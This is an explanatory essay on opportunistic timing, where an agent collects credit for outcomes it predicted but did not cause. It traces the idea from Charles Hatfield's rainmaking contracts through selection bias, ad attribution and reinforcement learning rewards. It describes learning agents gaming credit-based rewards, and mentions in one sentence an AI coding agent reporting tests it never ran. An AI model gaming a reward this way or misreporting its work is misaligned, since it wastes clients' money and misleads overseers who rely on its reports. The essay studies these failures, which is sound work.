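# Agents that take credit for predicted outcomes they did not cause

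## What does it mean to take credit for an outcome one only predicted?

Opportunistic timing means choosing to act when a good outcome is already likely, then taking credit for it. It can work wherever people judge an agent by what follows its actions. A rainmaker who earns a fee if rain falls soon after the work begins could earn it by making rain or by starting when rain was already coming, and the client's rain gauge would show the same reading either way. Advertising systems, trading programs and the people who run them can be in the same position. Rainmaking is the easier case to start with because the fee usually depended on a single measurement and many of the weather records survive.

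### The San Diego contract

Charles Hatfield, a sewing-machine salesman in Southern California, began evaporating secret chemicals from pans on top of wooden towers in 1902, claiming that the vapour brought rain. Patterson (1970) reconstructed his most famous job from newspapers and interviews with people who were there. On 13 December 1915, the San Diego city council voted four to one to accept Hatfield's offer to fill the Morena Reservoir by 20 December 1916 for $10,000. If he failed, the city would owe nothing. The reservoir held about five billion gallons, a third of its capacity, and had never been full since its construction in 1897. The council asked its lawyers for a written contract, but they did not produce one.

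Hatfield was at work by 1 January. Heavy rain began on the 10th, a second and worse storm arrived on the 26th, and by dawn the next day nearly five feet of water was pouring over the Morena spillway. The city recorded 28.01 inches of rain at the reservoir that month. The second storm also destroyed the Lower Otay Dam, and later estimates put the deaths from the dam's failure at around 20.

When Hatfield asked for his money, the city attorney, Terence Cosgrove, asked whether he expected payment for "what nature did". Hatfield said no. He had already claimed in writing that his work accounted for four billion gallons, so Cosgrove told the council that Hatfield had promised ten billion, delivered four and earned nothing. Moore and one other councilman thought the city should pay because the deal was to fill the reservoir, and it had filled. The lawyers later offered to recommend the full fee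 if Hatfield would sign a statement accepting responsibility for the flood, but he refused. Courts in two damage suits ruled that the rain was an act of God. Hatfield's suit against the city remained pending until a court dismissed it in 1938.

Moore's test was whether the reservoir filled after Hatfield started, while Cosgrove's was whether Hatfield caused it to fill. The council had agreed to something like Moore's test, but insisted on Cosgrove's once it had a flood to answer for.

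### The parts of the problem

Every case of this kind involves an agent that can act or hold back, an outcome that somebody values, and a forecast, which is any information the agent has about how likely the outcome is. A table of monthly rainfall is a forecast, and so is a dark sky. An attribution rule determines which outcomes count as the agent's. It normally includes an attribution window, the time after an action during which an outcome still counts. The outcomes that meet the rule are the credited outcomes, and the agent's reward depends on them.

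Hatfield's career shows several rules for deciding which rain to credit to him. For his first paid job, near Pasadena in February 1904, the rain had to come within a short window, because friends told the newspapers that his method needed at least three hours and at most five days. Rain reached Los Angeles about two days after he set up, on an evening when the local Weather Bureau forecaster had predicted none. The city's churches had also held a day of prayer for rain that Sunday. The Los Angeles *Herald* listed the prayers, Hatfield and natural causes as possible explanations without choosing between them, and the order of events gave little basis for a choice.

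In 1921 Hatfield made a contract with farmers around Medicine Hat, Alberta. According to the Manawatu Herald's *Rain by Contract* (1921), it covered three months and a radius of 100 miles, and it credited half the rainfall to nature and half to Hatfield. His credit therefore grew with every inch that fell, whatever caused it. According to another newspaper report, *Rain to Order*, the farmers instead allowed nature a fixed three inches and paid $1,000 for each inch above that. A fixed allowance works better than a fixed share if it is close to what would have fallen without Hatfield, but otherwise it can also credit him with rain he didn't cause.

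### Would it have happened anyway?

Statisticians define an action's contribution as the difference between two possible outcomes in the same case, Y(1) if the agent acts and Y(0) if it does not.

Hatfield once estimated the rainfall both with and without his work. In March 1912 he was in Hemet, California, to start a job under a draft contract that paid $1,000 an inch for up to four inches of rain. Rain was already falling, and a county bee inspector named A. K. Whidden asked him what he could have done with such a storm. According to Patterson, Hatfield answered that the storm might bring three inches and that he could make it three and a half. Whidden was sure of the substance of this answer but less sure of the figures. On these figures, the rainfall without Hatfield's work, Y(0), was 3 inches, the rainfall with it, Y(1), was 3.5 inches, and the contribution he claimed was half an inch.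 If the whole storm had counted, he would have collected $3,500, although the half inch he claimed to add was worth only $500 at the contract's price.

Many outcomes are yes-or-no matters, such as whether a reservoir fills. Then Y takes the value 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not, and the useful quantities are probabilities:

- Baseline probability = P(Y(0) = 1), the chance that the outcome happens if the agent does not act.
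- Effect = P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1), the chance with the action minus the baseline probability.

An outcome is exogenous if it does not depend on what the agent does, so Y(1) and Y(0) are always equal and the effect is zero. A caused outcome happens with the action and would not have happened without it, so Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. A client who pays whenever the outcome follows the action pays for caused outcomes, but also for outcomes that would have happened anyway (Y(1) = Y(0) = 1). A rainmaker who cannot affect the weather is paid only for rain that would have fallen anyway.

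Nobody ever observes both values. Hatfield ran his tower through January 1916, so no one could measure how much rain would have fallen that month without it. People relied on indirect evidence instead. The Weather Bureau's San Diego office pointed out that the storm was general along the West Coast. Fred Binney, a real-estate broker who promoted Hatfield, responded by comparing Morena with Lake Cuyamaca, which is higher in the mountains and normally much wetter. By 27 January, Cuyamaca was still 4.79 inches short of its yearly average, while Morena had passed its own by 4.50. Binney called this scientific proof. It is an attempt to estimate Y(0), but a weak one, because rain from a single storm need not fall in proportion to yearly averages and Binney made the comparison after he had the rainfall figures.

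The Spokesman-Review recounts that in 1920, when the rainmaker Hatfield had a contract near Ephrata, Washington, the Spokane Weather Bureau meteorologist Charles Stewart predicted that the area would get exactly its normal rainfall for the season, a little under an inch. His prediction gave people a baseline for judging Hatfield's result. Scientists who tested cloud seeding after the Second World War also lacked a reliable baseline, because they had picked the seeding days themselves. Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand* reports that some later studies chose the days by coin flip.

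### Did Hatfield know that rain was coming?

Writers often describe Hatfield as a good student of the weather who sold people rain that was already on its way, and some evidence supports this. Patterson reports that he often studied rainfall tables in the Pasadena and Los Angeles libraries. In a 2016 essay, the journalist Cynthia Barnett cites the historian James Fleming's argument that Hatfield had almost unbeatable odds because he always worked in the rainy season and his contracts covered a hundred-mile radius. The fact-checking site Snopes adds that January is the middle of San Diego's rainy season and that the deal gave him a full year.

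The case is strongest for Alberta. In The Western Producer's *Rainmaker takes credit for spring snow* (2004), the Environment Canada climatologist David Phillips describes checking the 37 years of records before the 1921 contract. Hatfield needed about 100 millimetres of rain between May and July. The Medicine Hat area had received at least 125 in all but eight of those years, so the baseline probability was 78% or higher. "He almost couldn't have failed," Phillips said. The farmers seem to have used a much shorter record. The Manawatu Herald reports Hatfield as saying that the district had averaged under two inches (50 millimetres) over the previous four years, and two inches was the "normal" above which they agreed to pay. If those figures are right, the farmers based their idea of normal on drought years, and Hatfield only had to bet that rainfall would return to its usual level, without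 foreseeing any particular storm.

The San Diego case fits the story badly. Patterson notes that Hatfield usually set the payoff point above normal rainfall, and in San Diego the payoff point was a full reservoir, which had not happened in eighteen years. If the reservoir had even a one in six chance of filling each year, the probability of eighteen straight misses would be less than 4%, so the chance of a fill in any given year was probably low. The Weather Bureau predicted the January rains but not their volume, and Hatfield had made his offer weeks earlier. A history columnist for the San Diego Reader once wrote that Hatfield chose his moment knowing that the county flooded every eleven years, but later wrote "Now I'm not so sure" after reading that four separate air masses had met over Southern California that month.

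Hatfield probably knew the seasons well and was also extraordinarily lucky in January 1916. The San Diego job shows how a contract can pay for a result that follows the work, whether or not the work caused it, but it is weak evidence that anyone exploited a forecast.

### Four things that look similar

A clearer example of opportunistic timing comes from 1891, when Congress paid for rainmaking experiments with explosives in Texas. *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (Fleming, 2006) reports that Robert Dyrenforth, the patent lawyer in charge, arrived in August at the onset of the rainy season. He concluded that explosions could bring rain when conditions were favourable, and warned farmers that bombarding a dry sky would be useless. Anyone who follows that advice will often see rain after explosions, whether or not the explosions cause it.

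Luck can produce the same record for a while. C. W. Post, the breakfast-cereal manufacturer, owned a ranch in the Texas Panhandle and tried to break a drought there with dynamite. Several bombardments brought no rain. In August 1911 his men set off 1,000 two-pound charges in quick succession, an inch of rain fell soon afterwards, and Post declared himself satisfied. Nothing suggests that he had a forecast. Over many attempts, someone who acts at arbitrary moments will succeed at about the baseline rate, whereas someone with a forecast can beat that rate for as long as the forecast holds up. Hatfield argued in 1919 that luck would not favour the same man "something like five hundred times running." That is a reasonable argument against luck (if one accepts his count), but a man who worked only when rain was likely could also have a long run of successes. An agent can even succeed without a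 forecast by setting no deadline. Howkins (2011), reviewing a book by Fleming, mentions the rainmakers of the Mandan people of the Upper Missouri, who kept trying until it rained.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it brings about the outcome it describes. Suppose a widely read newsletter announces that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The newsletter affected the outcome, and may deserve blame for it, because the bank would otherwise have survived. In opportunistic timing, by contrast, the agent does not change the outcome it takes credit for.

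An agent can also create a problem in order to solve it. Suppose a reservoir keeper drains the reservoir at night and collects a fee for refilling it in the morning. To see that the keeper has achieved nothing overall, one has to consider what would have happened if the keeper had done nothing since the evening before. Considering only what would have happened without the morning's work makes the keeper seem helpful, because the reservoir would have stayed empty.

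False reporting is a different offence from opportunistic timing. A rainmaker who bills for a month at a tower he never lit has lied about the work, as has an AI coding agent that reports tests it did not run. Other people have tampered with the record of the outcome. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an 1871 newspaper report that speculators betting on rainfall sometimes blocked the rain gauge's pipes. An inspector can catch either kind of fraud by checking the logs against the facts. Opportunistic timing would pass that check, because the tower ran, the rain fell afterwards, and the gauge measured it correctly.

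### Why intent does not matter

Hatfield may well have been sincere. Patterson writes that most people who talked with him at any length thought he had convinced himself, and The Irish Times' *Tickling the clouds to water the Sahara* says that nobody ever convincingly showed him to be a fraud. Howkins asks whether the rainmakers' beliefs even mattered, but they made no difference to the fee. A salesman who goes back to the kind of contract that paid last time could drift towards wet seasons and drought-year baselines without ever planning to deceive anyone.

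The pattern can arise without anyone claiming credit. From Plutarch onwards, writers remarked that rain tends to follow great battles, and in 1871 Edward Powers published a book arguing that artillery was the cause. Congress authorized $2,500 to test the idea. Fleming thinks there was most likely no real correlation, and that generals chose to fight during breaks in the weather. They wanted dry ground, and a battle that starts between rains will often have rain after it, so their choice of day was enough to make artillery seem to cause rain.

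A learning system can take credit for an outcome it only predicted without having a concept of credit or a wish to mislead. Suppose a program decides each morning whether to run a machine that has no influence on the weather. It earns one point if it runs the machine and rain falls that day, but loses 0.2 points for the fuel used in each run. Rain follows 60% of cloudy mornings and 5% of clear ones, so running the machine gains an average of 0.4 points on cloudy mornings and loses an average of 0.15 on clear ones. A program that tries both options and repeats whichever has scored better will end up running the machine only on cloudy mornings. Its score will rise because it uses clouds to predict rain and the scoring rule rewards rain that follows a run, but the amount of rain will not change.

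## How does a forecast turn into credit?

The rain machine at the end of the last section had no effect, so it was easy to tell that its score was misleading. Most things people pay for have some effect. An advertisement persuades some buyers and also reaches people who had already decided to buy, and the sales figures count both groups. Some short algebra shows what makes up the total.

### Splitting the observed difference

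Suppose a client keeps a log of many days. The agent acted on some of them and held back on others, and the log records what happened each day. The obvious way to judge the agent is to take the average outcome on the days when it acted and subtract the average on the other days. Write E[Y | acted] for the first of these averages. When the agent acts, the log shows Y(1), the outcome with the action, and otherwise it shows Y(0), so

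Observed difference = E[Y(1) | acted] − E[Y(0) | did not act]

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | acted], which is the average outcome that the acted-on days would have had if the agent had held back:

Observed difference = (E[Y(1) | acted] − E[Y(0) | acted]) + (E[Y(0) | acted] − E[Y(0) | did not act])

The first bracket is the average effect on the days when the agent acted. The second is the selection term, the difference in baseline between the days when the agent acted and the days when it did not. The identity holds for any log, however the agent chose its days. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same split and calls the second bracket selection bias. Random assignment makes this term zero on average. Without randomization it can be arbitrarily large, although for a yes-or-no outcome it cannot exceed 100 percentage points. Both brackets contain E[Y(0) | acted],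 which is not in the log.

The selection term can also be negative. Scott Cunningham's chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* describes a hypothetical doctor who knows how long each of ten COVID patients would live with and without a ventilator, and who ventilates only the five who would gain. Those five gain 4.4 years on average, but they were much sicker to begin with, and without ventilators they would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other five. In the log, ventilated patients therefore live an average of 0.4 years less than the rest (4.4 − 4.8), and a reader might conclude that the doctor was doing harm.

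### A thousand days

An invented example shows how large the selection term can get. An agent may act on 200 of 1,000 days, and each day either brings one good outcome or doesn't. The agent can tell three types of day apart in advance, but the client cannot:

- 200 A days, with a baseline probability of 90%. Acting adds 1 point.
- 200 B days, with a baseline probability of 20%. Acting adds 15 points.
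- 600 C days, with a baseline probability of 5%. Acting adds 1 point.

If the agent never acts, the client can expect 180 + 40 + 30 = 250 outcomes. The attribution rule credits the agent with every outcome on a day when it acted. An agent that acts on all the A days therefore gets credit for 200 × 0.91 = 182 outcomes and causes 200 × 0.01 = 2 of them. If it acted on all the B days instead, it would get credit for 70 outcomes and cause 30 of them.

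The client now compares the outcome rate on days when the agent acts with the rate on days when it doesn't. When the agent acts on A days, outcomes follow 91% of its actions, while the other 800 days have 70 outcomes, or 8.75%. The difference is 82.25 percentage points, of which 1 is the agent's effect and 81.25 (90 − 8.75) are selection. When the agent acts on B days instead, the rates are 35% and 26.25%. The second rate is higher than before because the days without action now include all the A days. The difference is therefore only 8.75 points, although the agent's effect is 15.

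| Days acted on | Credited outcomes | Caused outcomes | Total outcomes | Observed difference (points) | Effect (points) | Selection term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 A days | 182 | 2 | 252 | 82.25 | 1 | 81.25 |
| 200 B days | 70 | 30 | 280 | 8.75 | 15 | −6.25 |
| 200 of the C days | 12 | 2 | 252 | −24 | 1 | −25 |

So the comparison makes acting on A days look more than nine times as effective as acting on B days, although it causes one-fifteenth as many outcomes. Collecting more days of data would make the client's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

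### What a better forecast is worth

The selection term depends on how well the agent can pick out days with a high baseline. If it acts on a share *a* of all days, some rearranging gives

Selection term = (average baseline on acted-on days − average baseline on all days) / (1 − *a*)

For the A days this is (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.8125, as before. With the share fixed at one fifth, the agent can increase the term only by finding days with a higher baseline, which requires a forecast. The next table covers four forecasts and assumes that the agent always acts on the 200 days that look most promising, breaking ties at random.

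| What the agent can tell in advance | Credited outcomes | Caused outcomes | Selection term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every day looks like 25% | 57.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| C days from the rest | 126 | 16 | 37.5 |
| A, B and C days from one another | 182 | 2 | 81.25 |
| Exactly which days will bring the outcome anyway | 200 | 0 | 93.75 |

In the last row, the extreme case, the agent knows exactly which 250 days will bring the outcome anyway, so it can act on 200 of them, get credit every time and cause nothing. The number of caused outcomes rises and then falls as the forecast improves. It rises at first because a rough forecast steers the agent away from C days, where there is little to gain, and half of its actions land on B days by accident.

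A finer forecast never reduces the selection term an agent can obtain, because the agent could always ignore the extra detail and choose as it did before. This is a special case of a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1951. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) summarizes it, anyone who maximizes expected utility will prefer one well-calibrated set of forecasts to another if the first is a mean-preserving spread of the second (it has the same average, but its probabilities are pushed further towards 0 and 1).

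"Well-calibrated" means that of the days given a 30% chance of rain, 30% turn out wet. A client can't learn much from calibration alone about how much room the agent has to claim credit. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives an example from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, in which one weatherman always announces the long-run average and another announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. In the 1,000-day example, they would be the agents in the top and bottom rows of the table.

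A good forecaster doesn't have to use the forecast this way. The agent that can tell A, B and C days apart could instead act on the B days and cause 30 outcomes. Its choice depends on how the client pays.

### Which days the payment selects

Each action adds, on average, the baseline plus the effect to the agent's credited outcomes. At $1 per credited outcome, the agent would earn $182 by acting on A days and $70 by acting on B days, so it acts on A days. If the client pays for all outcomes, whether or not the agent acted, the total is 252 if the agent acts on A days and 280 if it acts on B days, so it acts on B days. This total includes the baseline on days without action, so moving actions from one day to another changes the payment only through the effect.

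Another drawback of paying for credited outcomes is that credit is easiest to collect on the days with the least room for improvement. On a day with a 90% baseline, an action can raise the probability by at most 10 percentage points.

Online advertising has a well-studied version of the problem, in which the agent is often a publisher (a website or network that shows the ads) and the outcome is a conversion, such as a purchase. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) describes a publisher with two equal groups of users. Group A users always buy, with or without the ad. Group B users never buy without it, and half of them buy with it. The advertiser cannot tell the groups apart, and bids $4 times the conversion rate it observed in the previous period. If the publisher shows ads only to group A, the next bid is $4. If it shows them to both groups, the bid is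 $3, and if only to group B, $2. With no ads and so no data, the advertiser would also bid $2. The publisher therefore gets no higher bid for persuading half of group B than for showing no ads. This happens even though nobody has promised a bonus for credited sales, because the advertiser treats a high conversion rate as a sign of quality.

A company can create the same incentive among its own staff. *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Parush and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a team that contacts customers to stop them from cancelling. If managers judge the team by how many of the contacted customers stay, it does best by contacting "sure things", who were never going to leave. If managers instead judge it by cancellations across the whole customer base, it does best by contacting people it can persuade to stay.

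Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, tested the two approaches with real campaigns on Yahoo's ad-buying platform. They split users at random into three equal groups. One group saw none of the advertiser's ads through the platform. For the second, a "value-based" program bid most for users who were likely to buy after seeing the ad. For the third, a "lift-based" program bid most for users whose chance of buying would rise most if they saw the ad. Five advertisers took part. Each gave both programs the same budget and paid a fixed price per credited purchase or other action, so both programs ended up with the same number of credits.

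For one advertiser, each program got credit for 200 actions. The group without ads produced 1,892 actions, the value-based group 2,016 and the lift-based group 2,471. By that comparison, the value-based program caused 124 actions and the lift-based program 579, so credit can be lower than an agent's contribution as well as higher. The lift-based group produced more actions than the value-based group for all five advertisers, although one difference was only 32 actions in about 1,500 and could easily be chance. The lift-based program also spent between 1.2% and 37.8% more on ad space in every campaign for the same revenue, so a platform that switched to it would have served its customers better but earned less.

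Paying for the total removes the reason to prefer A days, but the agent still has to find the B days. In *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017) use the average outcome over all cases as their objective, which is equivalent to paying for the total. They warn that a common method, building one model of the outcome for each possible action and picking the action with the best prediction, often works badly when effects are small compared with the differences between cases. The models become good at predicting who will respond but miss what the action changes. An agent with the right incentive could therefore still put its effort in the wrong places, because baselines are easier to learn than effects.

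### Changing the attribution rule

So far the agent has gotten credit only for outcomes on the day it acts. Suppose the days come in random order and the client widens the attribution window to five days, the day of the action and the four after it. Acting on A days now earns credit for about 223 outcomes and acting on B days for about 194, because many outcomes on other days fall inside a window. The actions still cause 2 and 30 outcomes, respectively. But an agent can now get more credit than either without a forecast by acting every fifth day. Every day then falls inside a window, so the agent gets credit for all of the roughly 258 outcomes while causing about 8.

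With a wide window, an agent therefore gains more from blanket coverage than from good timing. Once the window reaches nine days, acting on B days earns more than acting on A days, because nearly every outcome earns credit anyway and the agent can add to the count only by causing more. But the client is then paying for almost all of the 250 outcomes that would have happened without the agent. These results also depend on the random order of the days. If good days come in runs, as wet weather often does, an agent with a forecast can act at the start of a run and get credit for several outcomes with one action. A very short window misses any effect that takes time to appear.

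Charging the agent for each action to reduce waste changes how many days are worth acting on, but not which days the agent prefers, because the cost is the same every day. At $1 per credited outcome, an A day is worth acting on at any cost below 91 cents, a B day below 35 cents and a C day below 6 cents. Raising the cost to 40 cents would stop all work on B days but not on A days. If the client could pay $1 per caused outcome instead, B days would be worth acting on at costs up to 15 cents, and A and C days only up to 1 cent.

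Cost is a more useful measure for the client. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) recommends reporting the cost per incremental action, which is the cost of showing an ad divided by its effect. If an action costs 10 cents, each caused outcome costs $10 on A days and about 67 cents on B days. Dividing by credited outcomes instead gives 11 cents on A days and 29 cents on B days, which reverses the ranking.

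Many advertisers give all the credit to the last ad a customer saw before buying, a rule called last-touch attribution. With a single agent, the rule does no more than prevent double counting, but with several it lets one agent take credit for another's work. Suppose a sales team calls customers on the mornings of B days and raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 35%, and another agent then sends a useless reminder every afternoon. All 70 sales would have happened without the reminders, but the reminders get credit for all of them, including the 30 that the team caused.

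Competition between agents can reduce the problem a little, but only by splitting the easy credit among more of them. If two agents both act on A days, and each is equally likely to be last, they get about 91 credits each, which is still more than the 70 an agent would get by having the B days to itself. With three agents, each gets about 61, so one of them would do better to move to B days, where its work is useful.

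The last-touch rule also gives agents a reason to wait. Forecasts usually improve as the outcome approaches, while the time left to influence it shrinks. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017) notes that standard bidding models tend to bid more for a user who has just clicked on an ad, and suggests that another ad adds little at that point. *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of publishers competing to show the last ad. In this model, the rule can raise the advertiser's profit when publishers are fairly unsure who will be last, because it discourages them from relying on one another's ads. But publishers show too many ads if they can accurately predict who will be last.

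A rule that measures each publisher's contribution more accurately is not necessarily better for the advertiser. In Huang's simulations, based on a bidding experiment with one advertiser and two publishers, rules that shared credit according to estimated causal effects earned the advertiser less than last-touch attribution did. The best rule paid a publisher only if it alone had shown the user an ad, and it raised the return on investment by roughly 20–40% over standard rules. Huang argues that when several publishers choose to show the same user an ad, showing it was probably cheap for each of them, so the advertiser need not pay much. But the rule would still pay a lone publisher for showing ads to people who would have bought anyway.

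### What the exploit requires

Opportunistic timing requires a predictable outcome, freedom over when to act, and payment that depends on having acted. The action can be useless, as with the rain machine, or have a real effect, as on the A days. Removing any one of these conditions stops the exploit, but the side effects differ.

If the agent cannot predict the outcome, its 200 actions fall on an average mix of days. Outcomes follow 28.8% of its actions and occur on 25% of the other days, so comparing the two rates gives exactly the true effect, 3.8 points. But the agent still gets credit for all 57.6 outcomes that follow its actions, though it caused only 7.6, so the client overpays even when the agent hasn't timed its actions. In practice, a client can rarely keep a forecast from an agent, and doing so could also remove information the agent needs to find the B days.

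If someone else picks the 200 days at random, the agent has no freedom over timing, and the figures are the same. Cunningham simulates this with a "Bad Doctor" who ventilates the first 50,000 of 100,000 patients to arrive, whatever their condition. The observed difference is 0.56 years, very close to the true average effect of 0.59. With a doctor who chooses perfectly, the observed difference is only 0.24 years, although the ventilated patients gain 4.73 years on average. Cunningham concludes that choosing well helps patients but makes the data worse. The same trade-off appears in the 1,000 days, where random timing causes 7.6 outcomes and a well-meaning agent acting on B days would cause 30. A fixed timetable removes the selection term only if the timetable is unrelated to the baseline. Hatfield's Alberta contract fixed the months of work, but enough rain was likely in those months anyway.

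The remaining option is to reward an outcome equally whether or not the agent acted. The agent can then keep its forecast and its freedom to choose when to act, and its best choice is to act on B days. Similarly, in Berman's model, a publisher that earns a commission on every purchase, including purchases by people who saw no ad, has no reason to show ads to people who would buy anyway. But it shows too many ads to everyone else, and the advertiser would make more profit by paying for each ad.

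Paying for the total number of outcomes can be expensive. At $1 per outcome, the client in the 1,000-day example would pay $280 even though the agent caused only 30 of the outcomes. Subtracting a fixed $250 would remove the excess without changing the agent's incentive, but the client would need to know the baseline total, and the farmers of Medicine Hat show how easily a client can get it wrong. Paying for the total also works less well when many agents share the work, because each can be paid for the others' efforts while doing little itself.

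## Does reinforcement learning teach an agent to do this?

It does if the reward depends on the agent having acted. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The program that ran the rain machine on cloudy mornings learned this way. If it had earned a point for every rainy day, whether or not it ran the machine, it would have learned to leave the machine off and save the fuel.

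### How a reward changes an agent

An agent often takes many actions before it gets a reward, so the training method has to decide which of them to strengthen, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest solution as "post hoc ergo propter hoc" (after this, therefore because of this), since it credits each action with all the reward that comes later. An action can therefore get credit for reward it did not cause, like a rainmaker who is paid for any rain that follows, but these errors can cancel out over many attempts.

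The standard example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent has a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s and depends on some adjustable numbers θ. After taking action a and receiving reward R, the program changes θ by a small multiple of

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. A larger reward produces a larger step. On average the steps follow the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, so REINFORCE is called a policy gradient method.

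Now suppose that part of the reward, b, does not depend on what the agent does. Summing over the possible actions, its average contribution to the step is

b × Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If b is random, its average takes its place. In the rain example, a rainy day strengthens running the machine if the program ran it, and strengthens leaving it off if the program left it off. These pushes cancel on average, even on cloudy mornings when rain is easy to forecast.

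If the agent receives b only after acting, nothing balances the push towards acting. The A, B and C days from the last section show the difference. Suppose an agent starts by acting half the time on each type of day, pays 10 cents per action, and learns by adjusting its log-odds of acting separately for each type. The average step for each type is a quarter of the difference in expected reward between acting and holding back.

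| Type of day | Average step if every outcome pays $1 | Average step if only credited outcomes pay $1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline 90%, effect 1 point) | 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.10) = −0.0225 | 0.25 × (0.91 − 0.10) = +0.2025 |
| B (baseline 20%, effect 15 points) | 0.25 × (0.15 − 0.10) = +0.0125 | 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.10) = +0.0625 |
| C (baseline 5%, effect 1 point) | 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.10) = −0.0225 | 0.25 × (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.0100 |

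When every outcome is rewarded, the baseline probability cancels out and the agent learns to act only on B days. Rewarding only credited outcomes teaches it to act on A days as well, and the push towards A days is the strongest in the table.

### The price of irrelevant rewards

A reward that the agent cannot influence still slows learning. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a program that adjusts a mobile phone network and loses points for every customer with a slow connection. News events and traffic accidents change the number of customers, which affects the score far more than the program's settings do, so the program needs many trials to learn what a setting does. The paper proves that if the total reward is the sum of an exogenous part, which the agent cannot influence,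 and a part that depends on the agent, any policy that is best for the second part alone is also best for the total. Removing the exogenous part therefore leaves the goal unchanged and usually speeds up learning.

Their theorem does not help an agent that is rewarded for outcomes it is credited with. Rain is exogenous, but a reward for rain that follows a run depends on the run. Under their definitions, the whole reward belongs to the part the agent controls, so a program that removed exogenous rewards would leave it in place.

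The usual way to reduce noise is to replace R with R − V(s), where V(s) is the average reward the agent can expect from its current situation under its current policy. Researchers call V(s) a baseline, but it is different from the baseline probability of an outcome. By the argument above, subtracting V(s) leaves the average step unchanged.

If every outcome is rewarded, the agent in the table needs about 1,600 A days before the average push against acting is twice its standard error. Subtracting V(s) cuts this to about 170. If only credited outcomes are rewarded, the push towards acting on A days reaches the same threshold after about five days, even without the subtraction. The agent can therefore learn to collect easy credit much faster than it could have learned that acting on A days wastes money.

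The cancellation holds for the plain policy gradient, but practical algorithms modify that gradient. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that many algorithms clip large updates, which can favour answers the model was already likely to give. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct over half of them from their first 60%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a third explanation, that flaws in the evaluation produced the apparent gains. Whichever is right, developers cannot assume that an irrelevant reward is harmless because its average gradient is zero.

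### When total reward and uplift agree

The last section recommended paying for total outcomes, and a result about marketing gives a precise version of the case for it. Hsieh, Kasiviswanathan and Kveton (2022), in *Uplifting Bandits*, consider a company that repeatedly chooses one of several campaigns and then sees what every customer spends. Each campaign affects only some customers, but the reward is the spending of all of them. Let r(a) be the expected total under campaign a and r(0) the expected total with no campaign. The uplift of campaign a is r(a) − r(0). Since r(0) is the same whichever campaign the company chooses,

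r(a) − r(b) = uplift(a) − uplift(b)

and the campaign with the highest total also has the highest uplift.

The A and B days fit this equation because their total outcomes, 252 and 280, differ by 28, and so do their caused outcomes, 2 and 30. The equivalence depends on including customers the campaign did not reach, just as the totals for the A and B days include the days without action.

Hsieh and colleagues also show that a program can learn faster by estimating uplift directly. They measure its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best campaign. If there are m customers and each campaign affects L of them, estimating uplift reduces the bound on regret from a multiple of m² to a multiple of L². When each campaign affects 10 customers out of 100, the bound is a hundred times smaller. In a simulation based on advertising data for 100,000 people, programs that estimated uplift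 did much better than those that used only the total, but they did considerably worse when they also had to learn whom each campaign affected.

Hsieh and colleagues propose a program for a company that can contact only a limited number of customers in each round. The program picks the customers with the highest estimated uplift.

### Learning from someone else's log

Even an agent with a well-designed reward can learn a bad policy from records of earlier decisions. Suppose an operator could recognize A days and acted on all 200 of them, but the log records only whether the operator acted and what happened. The log shows outcomes on 91% of the days with an action and 8.75% of the others. A program that learns from this log earns $1 for every outcome, credited or not, and pays 10 cents per action. Based on the log, acting every day looks like an excellent policy that would bring 910 outcomes.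 It actually brings 288, which leaves $188 after costs, whereas never acting would have earned $250.

Statisticians call the type of day a confounder, because it influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case, in which the earlier agent may have used information that the learner lacks, so the relation between actions and rewards in the log no longer represents the effect of acting. As *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, researchers usually assume that there are no hidden confounders, but a learner working from another agent's log has no control over how the actions were chosen.

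*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent that produced the logs could see all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the learner could not see the angle of the thigh joint. Standard methods performed poorly, and adding logs from a skilled controller did not help. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a partial remedy, tested on three simulated decision problems. A policy that used a proxy, meaning a recorded variable related to the hidden one, earned about 65% more than a standard policy, and its lead grew as the hidden influence became stronger. The result is encouraging, but the method requires a good proxy, and the tests were small.

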